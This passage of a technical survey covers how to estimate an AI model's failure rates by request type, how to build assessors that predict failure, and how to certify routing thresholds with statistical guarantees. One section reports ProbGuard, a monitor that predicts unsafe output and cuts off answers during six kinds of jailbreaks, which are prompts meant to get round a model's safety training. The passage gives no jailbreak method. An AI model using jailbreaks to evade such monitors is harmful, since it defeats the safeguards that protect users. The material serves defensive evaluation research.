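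Pooling still helps when there are many types and the goal is a low average error across them. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language-model benchmarks with 40 to more than 200 groups of questions. They drew small samples 1,000 times, estimated the accuracy of four small models on each group, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset. They pulled each estimate towards a regression's prediction for that group rather than towards one overall rate. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with the raw rates and 20% lower than with the regression alone. But on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most groups were large, pooling raised the error by 60% from a very low base.

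The same study contains two warnings for a router. It advises against choosing a method for its average error over all groups when only some of them are of interest. Its pooled intervals were about 20% narrower than ordinary ones, but their 95% guarantee applies to the average over groups rather than to each one. For the insurer, the intervals could always contain the true rate for three request types, contain it only 80% of the time for law, and still meet that guarantee.

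Later work has applied partial pooling to related problems. *PEBS* (2026), for example, applies the same weights to individual human raters. For routing, the insurer could use pooled rates to summarise many small types, but it should check each type's own interval before lowering that type's estimate below the threshold.

### What makes a good type

To route a request before the assistant answers, software must identify its type from the request alone. Types are most informative when their failure rates differ and the requests within each type are alike, but narrower types provide fewer examples for estimating a failure rate. If the insurer split law into ten equal subtypes, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about five from each. If all five answers in a subtype were correct, the insurer could conclude only that the subtype's failure rate is below 45%.

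Each rate also depends on how the classifier labels requests, and the requests it labels "law" may not be the ones a lawyer would call legal questions. If the classifier mislabelled 2% of account requests as "law", those 1,200 easy requests would lower the measured failure rate for "law" from 20% to 16%, even though the assistant had not improved.

Topic labels such as law and medicines are easy to understand and help identify who should review a request. But requests on the same topic can require very different work. For example, finding the deadline in a policy requires looking up a fact, while deciding whether a late report voids a customer's claim requires applying several clauses to her case.

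Clustering software can group requests that have no predefined categories. Fogliato and colleagues used it on four such datasets, converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its text and grouping questions with similar lists. But similar text doesn't guarantee similar difficulty. Removing these text features from their regression barely changed its precision, whereas removing the model's identity or confidence clearly reduced precision. An insurer that recalculated its clusters each month would also be unable to compare failure rates over time.

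A third option is to describe what a request demands of whoever answers it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025 preprint; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) presents 18 rubrics that rate a question on scales from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. A logic puzzle might score 4 on logical reasoning and 0 on understanding other people's beliefs.

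GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The levels it assigned agreed well with the consensus of five people (average rank correlation 0.86). The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the natural-science knowledge scale was 4.3.

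A set of civil-service exam questions that its creators presented as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so its label described only part of what it tested. Demand levels also predicted success on individual questions, with an average AUC of 0.84 across the 15 models. The AUC fell to 0.81 on tasks that the predictor had not seen and 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly also reached 0.84, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that predictions based on demand levels transfer better than predictions based on wording, at least for benchmark questions with checkable answers. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate of the 15 models, and the researchers acknowledge that few of the questions were difficult enough to challenge the best models.

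*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) builds on this work by tying the levels to the estimated share of the world's population that could answer each question.

The insurer would still need its topic labels if it added demand scales. The rubrics count both law and medicine as applied sciences, so the knowledge scales would not separate the requests that need a paralegal from those that need a pharmacist. The insurer also could not measure a failure rate for every combination of levels, since 18 scales with six levels each give about 100 trillion combinations. It could instead split its law requests by their level on one scale, such as logical reasoning, or feed all the levels into an assessor.

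### Types chosen after the failures are known

The insurer defined its four types before anyone saw the results. Suppose instead that an analyst searches the graded sample for types with high failure rates, when the assistant actually fails on 3.6% of requests of every kind. She divides the 1,000 requests into 20 groups of 50 by an irrelevant feature, such as the minute at which they arrived. Each group has a 3.4% chance of containing five or more failures, a failure rate of at least 10%. She therefore has about a 49% chance of finding at least one "type" with a rate that high. If she tries several ways of dividing the requests, she will almost certainly find one.

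Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for patients who respond unusually to a drug. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists the risks of testing many subgroups and reading too much into extreme results. It works with perhaps 10 to 30 subgroups that researchers specify in advance, and it recommends partial pooling for the estimates. Partial pooling would also help the analyst because, when the groups differ no more than expected by chance, the estimated *A* is close to zero and every group's estimate moves towards 3.6%.

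The analyst can still use failures to suggest new types. She might notice that many wrong answers concern policies bought abroad, write a rule that identifies such requests, and measure the failure rate on a fresh sample. The rule must use only information in the request. A type defined as "questions where the assistant overlooked a clause" would have a failure rate near 100%, but nobody could assign a request to it before the assistant had answered.

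### Guarantees on average, by type and by request

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate for legal questions is an average, but a customer wants to know how likely the system is to fail on her own question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how far a guarantee that holds on average can be extended to individual cases. It studies methods that predict a range for a numerical outcome, which an insurer could use to tell customers how many days a claim will take.

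A 95% guarantee on average means the range is right for 95% of all claims. The range could still be wrong for every claim about a foreign policy if it is right more often for other claims. A guarantee for each type requires the range to be right for 95% of the claims within each of the four types. A guarantee for each request requires it to be right for 95% of claims with exactly the same details as this customer's.

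Split conformal prediction uses held-out data to support the guarantee on average, assuming only exchangeability. The insurer measures how many days off a model's predictions were on *n* held-out claims and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. A new claim's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the margin covers it at least 95% of the time.

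No method can give the guarantee for each request in a useful form without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, who proved that when the details of a case vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length. The held-out data almost certainly contain no claim exactly like the new one, so they can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at its exact details, and a method that must be right without further assumptions has to allow for any outcome.

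The same problem affects failure rates, as the two hypothetical assistants from the first section show. One fails at random on 20% of law requests, and the other always fails on the same fifth. If the insurer grades each request once and no request recurs, both assistants produce the same kind of data, with a fifth of the answers marked wrong. Yet the chance of failure on the next customer's question is 20% with the first assistant and either 0% or 100% with the second. The insurer could tell the two cases apart only by assuming that similar requests fail at similar rates. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) concludes more generally that, without assumptions, nobody can estimate such case-specific quantities more accurately than they can predict the future outcomes themselves.

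A natural compromise is to require the ranges to be right for at least 95% of claims in every possible group that makes up at least, say, 5% of all claims. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough that they are wrong for at most 0.25% of all claims. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, they then affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues' theorem shows that no method can do essentially better, so the compromise requires a 99.75% guarantee on average and much wider ranges. By the same arithmetic, an overall failure rate of 3.6% is compatible with a failure rate of 72% on law if law makes up 5% of claims.

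The guarantee becomes practical when the insurer names the groups in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction calculates a separate margin for each type from that type's held-out claims. With 50 law claims, the margin at 95% is the 49th smallest error, and the guarantee then holds for law by itself. However, each type needs enough data of its own. A type with fewer than 19 held-out claims gets an infinite range at 95%, and at 99% even the 50 law claims would be too few for a finite one.

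Real groups often overlap. For example, a claim can concern law, come from a new customer and include an attachment. Barber and colleagues calculate a margin for each listed group and give each claim the largest margin among its groups. They prove that this works well when the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data, but is no better than the crude method when the collection is rich enough to separate the held-out claims in almost any way.

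Multicalibration extends the idea to predicted probabilities, requiring them to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group on a list, including groups that overlap. An algorithm can start with any predictions and look for a group where they are miscalibrated. If law requests with attachments fail 25% of the time when the prediction is 10%, it raises those predictions to 25% and searches again. The process ends because each correction reduces the average squared error. The insurer needs enough graded requests in each group to distinguish a real gap from chance. If the list contains no group for policies bought abroad, the predictions for those customers can still be badly wrong.

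## Predicting failure on a single request

No guarantee applies to the late claim alone, but an assessor can estimate its risk by assuming that similar requests fail at similar rates. An assessor, as Zhou and colleagues define it, uses the features of the individual task, so it can rank requests within a type by risk, which the type's overall failure rate can't do.

### Building an assessor

To build an assessor, the insurer runs the assistant on requests that were not used to train or tune it, and graders mark the answers. Each graded answer becomes a row of data that records the outcome and describes the request by features such as type, length and wording. The insurer trains a classifier on most of the rows to predict the outcome from the description, uses some of the remaining rows to adjust the classifier's settings, and tests it on the rest. If the insurer ran each request several times,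 or on several versions of the assistant, it must keep all the rows from one request in the same set, whether for training, adjustment or testing. Otherwise the assessor could reproduce a test request's outcome from its training data instead of predicting it.

Grades of the assistant's answers to questions in its own training data would mislead the assessor. Suppose engineers trained the assistant on 500 past legal questions and their correct answers, and it gets 490 of those right but fails on 20% of new ones. An assessor trained on those 500 grades would put the risk of failure on a new legal question at 2%. It would also have only ten failures to learn from, and those might have little in common with the failures on new questions.

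Even with held-out requests, failures are scarce. A random sample of 1,000 requests contains about 36 failures, so the insurer would have to grade about 28,000 requests to collect 1,000 failures. Grading equal numbers of each type would yield about 88 failures per 1,000 requests, but the insurer would again have to weight each type by its share of the traffic.

The insurer must also choose which measure of error to train the assessor on, and the best choice is not always the measure the insurer wants to predict. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, built assessors for models trained on 20 datasets of tabular data. In ten of the datasets the models predicted a number, as an insurer's model might predict how many days a claim will take. Assessors meant to predict squared error ranked cases better when they were trained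 on a "logistic" error and their predictions were converted back than when they were trained on squared error directly. With one common type of assessor, wins exceeded losses by eight across the ten datasets.

The logistic error of a prediction that is off by *e* is 2/(1 + exp(−*B*|*e*|)) − 1, with *B* set so that an average-sized error scores 0.5. If the average error is four days, a 40-day error counts 100 times as much as a four-day error when squared, but only twice as much on the logistic scale. Extreme cases therefore have less influence on training, which may explain the result. The study tested no language models, so for an insurer with pass-or-fail grades it is only a reason to compare several training objectives.

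### Four sources of signal

An assessor can predict failure from the request, the main model's internal activations, its stated confidence or the agreement between its repeated answers. These sources differ in how much computation the main model must do first.

| Source | What the main model does first | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | Nothing | A small classifier or a search of past requests |
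| Internal activations | Reads the request | Very little computing, but requires access to the model's internals |
| Stated confidence | Usually writes an answer | A short follow-up question |
| Agreement between answers | Writes several answers | A full answer for each repeat |

Predicting failure from the request alone can take very little computation. The assessor that Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built in *Reject Before You Run* makes about 1,450 comparisons per prediction, while a large language model performs billions of operations for each word fragment. The request's topic, wording and levels on demand scales can all serve as features.

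Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers read them with a probe, usually a simple classifier. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models' activations hold strong signals about the quality of answers even when the models themselves write poor answers. That result concerns grading a finished answer, which is easier than forecasting whether an answer will be right. An insurer that rents its assistant from another company usually can't see the activations.

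The insurer can gauge the assistant's confidence by asking how sure it is, or by using the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, which costs nothing extra if the provider reveals it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which different ways of extracting confidence correlated poorly with one another and only partly indicated correctness. It also describes models trained to estimate their chance of success before answering. Those models did satisfactorily on familiar tasks but struggled with new ones.

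Comparing repeated answers to the same request reveals random failures but misses consistent ones. Suppose the insurer asks an assistant five times whether a late report voids a claim, yes or no. If the assistant fails at random on 20% of runs, some answers will probably disagree, and the majority will be right 94% of the time. If it instead always fails on the same fifth of requests and this is one of them, it will give the same wrong answer five times and appear certain. An assessor that reads only the request can detect consistent failures like this one, but it can't tell which runs will fail at random.

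### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Let *r* be the predicted chance that a request fails, and let *y* be 1 if it does fail and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference over *n* requests:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*r* − *y*)².

A perfect predictor scores 0. The AUC compares every failure with every success:

AUC = (pairs in which the failure scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (failures × successes).

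A third measure, expected calibration error, reflects only calibration. It groups requests with similar predictions, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed failure rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size.

Suppose the assistant answers ten law requests and gets two wrong. One assessor gives each request a 20% risk of failure. Another gives the two failures 60% and the eight successes 40%.

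| | Constant score | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk given to the two failures | 20% | 60% |
| Risk given to the eight successes | 20% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but the insurer can't use it to choose which two requests to send to the paralegal. The ranked score is badly calibrated, but it is highest for exactly the two requests that fail. Their Brier scores are equal because the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate failures from successes. The insurer could correct the ranked score by using held-out requests to learn that "60%" means certain failure and "40%" means certain success. Relabelling the constant score wouldn't help the insurer choose, because every request would still have the same score.

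When failures are rare, a large improvement in ranking can barely change the Brier score. Over the insurer's whole month, predicting each type's own failure rate instead of 3.6% for every request lowers the Brier score only from 0.0347 to 0.0325, but raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.78. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the Brier score's scale depends on the share of failures, which makes it awkward for comparing models of different accuracy.

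AUC can also mislead when it covers a mix of easy and hard requests. The type-level rates have an AUC of 0.78 across all requests but 0.5 within law, because every law request gets the same score. An insurer that already routes by type should judge an assessor by its AUC within each type.

To see what an AUC means in practice, suppose the paralegal has time for 1,000 of the month's 5,000 law requests. A random 1,000 would include about 200 of the month's 1,000 failures. If the risk scores of failures and successes followed two bell curves of equal width, the 1,000 requests with the highest scores would include about 390 failures with an AUC of 0.7, and about 700 with an AUC of 0.92.

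### Assessors that read only the request

*Reject Before You Run* showed early on that a small assessor could predict a large model's failures. The assessor was trained on results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models, on tasks such as rewriting spreadsheet dates in a standard format, with up to ten examples in the prompt. It was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees, and it used simple features, such as whether the text contained digits or an "@" sign.

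On GPT-3's held-out results, the forest's AUC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answers. The forest's Brier score was also worse (0.135 against 0.110), mostly because of poorer calibration, which relabelling might fix. Rejecting every request to which the forest gave less than a 1% chance of success removed 5,114 failures, or 46% of the total, along with 226 correct answers.

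The rule would have saved about a fifth of the computing, but it would not have made GPT-3 dependable. Based on the study's counts, the failure rate among accepted requests would have fallen from 45% to 31%. The high AUC was also measured across prompts with zero to ten examples and models of very different sizes. Some of the forest's success therefore came from detecting a weak model or a prompt with few examples, which would not help an insurer that uses one assistant and one style of prompt.

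Results on PredictaBoard, a public benchmark for assessors, were much less encouraging. Pacchiardi and colleagues took the graded answers of 41 language models to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained 12 assessors for each model, 492 in total, by combining four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three kinds of classifier. Most assessors did about as well as chance, and only a few had an AUC near 0.7. Small language models trained as assessors did no better.

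PredictaBoard scores each pair of model and assessor by its coverage at a chosen failure rate, so a model that always fails can't score well just by being predictable. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Pairs with strong models kept many questions at a 20% failure rate, but coverage fell drastically at 10% and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. The best pair at one limit was often not the best at another. Coverage was lower still when the researchers applied the assessors to a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. An earlier study, *100 instances is all you need* (2024), also found that every assessor it tested became significantly less accurate on unfamiliar data.

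These tests give good reason for caution about low-compute assessors that use only text. They are weaker evidence about assessors that use activations, which PredictaBoard permits but its baselines did not use. The strongest model in the tests was a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Agents that rate their own work

The best evidence on 2026 systems comes from confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues collected from agents. The calibration of these ratings improved more consistently than their discrimination. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives results for 15 agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged over general-assistant and customer-service tasks. The calibration score (1 minus the expected calibration error) ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, while the AUC, which measures discrimination, ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75.

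The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks, but its confidence had an AUC of 0.54, making it almost useless for identifying the tasks the agent failed. Its Brier score was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a constant forecast of 80% would have scored at least 0.84 if the tracker averages accuracy and Brier scores over the same tasks. Under the same assumption, at most three of the 15 agents beat a constant forecast equal to their own accuracy. Princeton's combined predictability score uses only the Brier score, so AUC is a better guide for an operator choosing an agent for routing.

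Faulty grades can make these measurements look worse than they should. Of the 50 original airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An insurer whose graders misread clauses would have the same problem, and would also train its assessor to predict the graders' mistakes.

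### Predicting unsafe output

An assessor can also predict harm, even while the main model is still writing. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use an answer's first few tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time, to predict whether the full answer will be unsafe. To create training data, they stopped a model after 5 to 15 tokens and had it finish the answer 16 times. A judge model then marked each completion as safe or unsafe. If it marked four of the 16 unsafe, the training target for that opening was 25%.

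ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the request and the probabilities that the main model gave to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. It can make a prediction before the main model finishes its answer, and it doesn't need the model's activations. Huang and colleagues tested it on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of prompts. After ten tokens, it had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompt set. In one combination, it scored 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best of 13 alternatives, 0.152 for the model's stated confidence and 0.548 for a linear probe on its activations.

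The comparison favors ProbGuard because the same judge model produced its training and test targets, while the alternatives use other definitions of "unsafe". A version trained on the same targets but given only the tokens scored 0.016, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from learning the judge's labels rather than from the token probabilities. Definitions of "unsafe" vary widely. GPT-5 flagged 41% of the responses that one dataset labels safe, whereas ProbGuard's judge flagged 6%.

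Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to interrupt answers during six kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On each of two sets of harmful prompts, every kind succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with averages of 54% and 38% without a defence. They do not report ProbGuard's AUC or false-alarm rate. A system that interrupted every answer would reduce the success rate to zero, so the result doesn't show how many harmless answers ProbGuard would interrupt.

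### Learned routers and nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour routing, or kNN, is a simple alternative to a trained assessor. It finds the *k* graded requests with the most similar text and uses their failure rate as the predicted risk. If the assistant failed on 22 of the 100 graded requests most like the late claim, the predicted risk is 22%. With only 50 graded law requests, at least half of those 100 neighbours would come from other types, so the method needs many graded requests of the same type as the new one.

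More complex methods have done little or no better than kNN. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that kNN matched or exceeded more complex routers and needed less computing. It extrapolated that indexing 100,000 requests would take 28 seconds on a single processor core. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared kNN with 11 trained routers on five benchmarks, measuring how often each ranked a model that answered a question correctly above one that did not. The kNN scores ranged from 0.665 to 0.887. No trained router beat kNN by more than 0.006 on any benchmark, and on one benchmark none beat it.

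*LLMRouterBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 33 models and 21 datasets. Most of the ten routing methods it tested performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. These studies test how well routers choose between several models, whereas the insurer wants to predict whether one assistant will fail. But both tasks depend on knowing which requests a model will get right, so the insurer should require any assessor it buys to beat kNN on the insurer's own held-out requests.

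*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that the best routers score a few percentage points above the best single model, but about 20 points below a perfect router, which would pick a correct model whenever there was one. Luck probably accounts for part of that gap. If ten models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but no router could predict which one.

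### Failures that look like successes

Assessors may do poorly because the requests a model gets wrong look just like the ones it gets right. *The Routing Plateau* supports this view, attributing much of the shortfall across 21 routers to their failure to learn which individual questions each model answers correctly. People seem to find the task hard too. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one test in which people predicted GPT-4's success only marginally better than random guessing, and another study in which success on difficult tasks did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same field.

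By contrast, *Reject Before You Run* reported an AUC of 0.916, and Zhou and colleagues later obtained 0.84 with demand levels. Both results come from collections that mix easy and hard tasks, so the assessors may have succeeded largely by distinguishing the easy tasks from the hard ones. That is useful to an operator who has no request types, but it adds less for one who already routes by type. Together, the studies suggest that current methods can predict broad differences in difficulty but mostly can't predict differences between similar requests.

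A good assessor can have a low AUC, because random failures limit what any assessor can achieve. Suppose half of the insurer's law requests fail 5% of the time and the other half 35%, for an average of 20%. An assessor that knew every request's exact risk would have an AUC of only 0.73, since some low-risk requests fail and most high-risk requests succeed. Using it to send the riskier half to the paralegal would still catch 875 of the 1,000 failures and cut the failure rate on the law requests the AI handles from 20% to 5%.

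The insurer can test which explanation applies by running the same law requests several times. If different requests fail on each run, a better assessor would help little, and taking the majority answer from several runs would help more. If the same requests fail every time and the assessor still can't rank them, its features are missing some difference between those requests and the others, and access to the assistant's activations may be worth paying for. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found between identical runs probably explains at least part of their agents' low AUCs.

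## Setting a routing threshold with a statistical guarantee

An assessor ranks requests by risk, but the insurer must still set the maximum risk for requests the assistant keeps. Suppose its managers will accept a failure rate of at most 1% among those requests, compared with 3.6% across all requests. The insurer wants the highest coverage at which it can use a graded sample to show that the assistant meets this limit.

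### The risk–coverage curve

For a threshold *t*, coverage *c*(*t*) is the chance that a request has a risk score of *t* or less. The accepted failure rate is

*R*(*t*) = P(the score is at most *t* and the answer fails) / *c*(*t*).

Moving *t* from the lowest score to the highest traces the risk–coverage curve, which shows the failure rate among accepted requests at each level of coverage. At full coverage, this always equals the overall failure rate. If the insurer uses the failure rate of each request type as the score, the curve has only four points, from a 1% failure rate at 60% coverage to 3.6% at 100%. An assessor that ranks requests within types adds points between these and, if it ranks well, lowers the curve.

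The same model can have very different curves under different scores. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first score was the network's largest output, and the second measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the classifier's error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

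The failure rate among accepted requests usually rises with coverage, but it can fall. If the assessor wrongly gives its lowest risk scores to a group of difficult requests, the rate starts high and falls as coverage expands to easier ones.

### One calibration by hand

The insurer grades a new random sample of 3,000 requests that were not used to train the assistant or the assessor, and sorts them by risk score. The 2,000 requests with the lowest scores contain 8 failures, and the lowest 2,500 contain 20. The observed failure rates are 0.4% and 0.8%, so both sets appear to meet the 1% limit.

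To check whether luck could explain this, the insurer calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true rate were exactly 1%. It would expect 20 failures in 2,000 requests, and the binomial formula gives a 0.2% chance of 8 or fewer. That is below 5%, so the set passes at 95% confidence. In 2,500 requests it would expect 25 failures, and the chance of 20 or fewer is about 18%, so the larger set does not pass.

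The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side, leads to the same conclusions. The upper limit is 0.72% for the first set and 1.16% for the second. The larger set would have passed with 16 failures. If that set's true failure rate is 0.8%, the insurer would need roughly 7,000 kept requests in its sample to show that the rate is below 1%.

The threshold that passes has a coverage of 67%, so the assistant would keep about 66,700 requests a month and, at the observed rate, fail on about 270 of them. The other 33,300 would go to safer handling, compared with 5,000 when the insurer diverted only law requests.

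### Trying many thresholds on one sample

The 5% chance of error applies to a threshold the insurer chose before it saw the grades. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one that passes makes a pass by luck more likely, just as searching for request types after seeing the failures makes a chance finding more likely. The tests overlap heavily because each set contains all the smaller ones, but the chance of at least one wrong pass can still be well above 5%.

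The simplest protection is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several tests going wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances. An insurer that tries *N* thresholds can therefore run each test at 5%/*N*, a method called the Bonferroni correction. The set of 2,000 requests would still pass if the insurer tried up to 24 thresholds. With 1,001 thresholds, the set would pass only with four or fewer failures.

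Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search, which starts with a threshold in the middle of the sorted sample. If the upper bound is below the limit, the search moves to a threshold with higher coverage, and otherwise to one with lower coverage, halving the remaining range each time. A sample of *m* requests needs log₂ *m* tests, rounded up, which is 12 for 3,000 requests. Splitting the 5% equally across 12 tests gives each a level of 0.42%. At that level, the upper bound for 8 failures in 2,000 rises from 0.72% to 0.94%, which is still below the limit.

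Their proof treats the 12 thresholds as fixed, although each one depends on the results of earlier tests. The guarantee still holds if the true accepted failure rate rises steadily with coverage. Wrongly failing a good threshold then moves the search to stricter thresholds, which are also good, so the first wrong pass can happen only at one of 12 thresholds that the true curve determines in advance. If the true curve rises and falls, the insurer would be safer dividing by the number of thresholds the search could reach.

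Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers at 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the network's error rate was about 6.5% across all images. The method guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% while keeping 79% of the images, and the error rate on the images kept from a separate test set was 0.92%. On ImageNet, where the network had to name the right category out of 1,000, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 2% meant keeping only 23% to 26% of the images. No error rate in the reported tests exceeded its bound.

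The fixed-sequence test avoids dividing the 5% at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, recommend it for cases where the operator knows beforehand which thresholds are most likely to be safe. The insurer starts with the strictest threshold and tests it at the full 5%. If it passes, the insurer tests the next, and so on, but it must stop at the first failure. It then uses the last threshold that passed. Suppose the smaller sets in the sample contain the following numbers of failures:

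| Requests kept | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.60% | Pass |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | Pass |
| 1,500 | 5 | 0.33% | 0.70% | Pass |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.72% | Pass |
| 2,500 | 20 | 0.8% | 1.16% | Fail, so stop |

A threshold is bad if its true accepted failure rate exceeds 1%. The insurer can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, because testing stops at the first failure. That test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time, so the whole procedure errs at most 5% of the time. As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes, the argument depends on stopping immediately after the first failure. The insurer must also fix the order of the thresholds without looking at the grades, although it may look at the scores. The argument doesn't require a steadily rising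 curve or independent tests.

In Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments, fixed-sequence tests found noticeably less cautious settings than the Bonferroni correction. But these tests can fail at the first threshold for lack of data. At a 1% failure limit and 95% confidence, a threshold must keep at least 299 requests to pass, even if none of them fail. If the strictest threshold, which is tested first, keeps only 100 requests, the test stops there and certifies no threshold, even if later ones would have passed.

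*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) shows how testing can fail when it starts at the strictest threshold. The paper uses a grid of 59 thresholds to decide which intensive-care alarms to suppress, and the strictest can suppress no alarms at all, which leaves nothing to test. An earlier version that started there certified none of 45 combinations of data and risk limit. With a Bonferroni correction instead, 17 of 18 runs had at least one acceptable threshold, but only one of those 17 had an acceptable threshold at the strictest end.

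The insurer can avoid the problem by starting with the first threshold that keeps, say, 500 requests, since it can count them without looking at the grades. It can also start at several thresholds and divide the 5% among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest this when it is unclear where the best threshold lies, and *I-CALM* (2026) applies it to language models that may decline to answer.

Separate guarantees for different groups require more error-free cases. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) calculates the minimum each group needs for a 10% error limit at 90% confidence. One threshold and one group require 22 cases. With 20 thresholds and eight groups, each group needs 42 if it has its own fixed sequence, or 71 if a general correction covers all 160 combinations. By the same formula, an insurer that wanted a 1% limit for each of its four request types at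 95% confidence would need at least 437 error-free requests of each type, compared with 299 for a single guarantee.

### Searching from the permissive end

Uddin and colleagues search for a threshold in the opposite direction. Their router chooses between a simple model and a more accurate one. They first test the threshold that sends every request to the simple model, then try stricter ones, each at the full error level δ, and accept the first that passes. Citing the fixed-sequence principle, they conclude that the search needs no correction for multiple testing.

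The search needs a correction for multiple testing because it continues after failures until a threshold passes, so each bad threshold it tests could pass by luck. A fixed-sequence test would stop at the first failure. If it began at the permissive end, it would usually stop at full coverage and certify nothing.

Suppose the assessor's scores don't predict failure and the assistant fails on just over 1% of requests at every score. Every threshold then breaks the 1% limit, so any certificate is wrong. If the insurer grades 3,000 requests and uses 95% confidence, a fixed-sequence test that starts with the 299 lowest scores issues a certificate about 5% of the time, which is the error rate that 95% confidence allows.

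The permissive-end search issues a guarantee whenever any set passes. A set of 299 requests passes with no failures, a set of 473 with one, a set of 628 with two, and so on up to about 2,900 requests with 20. The chances that each of these is the smallest set to pass add up to about 20%, four times the promised 5% error rate. A larger sample would raise the total further, because there would be more sets to try.

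When scores rank requests well, both searches often end near the same threshold. They differ when the observed curve rises above the limit and then dips below it by chance, because the search from the permissive end selects a threshold in that dip. The insurer could keep that search and apply a Bonferroni correction, or it could start from the strict end and stop at the first threshold that fails.

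Uddin and colleagues' results are consistent with this criticism but don't prove it. With δ set at 10%, the failure rate on test data exceeded a 5% limit in 36% of cases, a 10% limit in 7 of 34 cases (21%), and limits of 20% or more in 7% to 12% of cases. They attribute the high figures to small routed sets and borderline cases, which is plausible because chance can push the rate on a small test set above the limit even when the true rate is below it. The percentages also leave out cases in which the method certified nothing, which count as successes under this kind of guarantee. A simulation with known failure rates would separate these effects.

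The same question arises with two thresholds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a language model to judge answers; the model searches the web when it is unsure and abstains if it remains unsure. The main method tries every pair of thresholds and, among those whose upper bound meets the limit, keeps the pair with the highest coverage. But the proof covers only a pair fixed in advance. The paper separately reports a more cautious, Bonferroni-corrected version, which an insurer should use if it needs the guarantee.

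### When a limit is achievable

Before choosing a threshold, the insurer can calculate how well its scores must separate good answers from bad ones. Uddin and colleagues derive this condition from four quantities: the share of requests that are safe to keep (π), the permitted failure rate (α), the share of safe requests that the main model keeps (TPR), and the share of unsafe requests that it keeps (FPR).

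Of all requests, π·TPR are safe and kept, and (1 − π)·FPR are unsafe and kept. The accepted failure rate meets the limit when

(1 − π)·FPR / [(1 − π)·FPR + π·TPR] ≤ α.

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the FPR terms gives (1 − π)(1 − α)·FPR ≤ πα·TPR, and therefore

TPR/FPR ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα).

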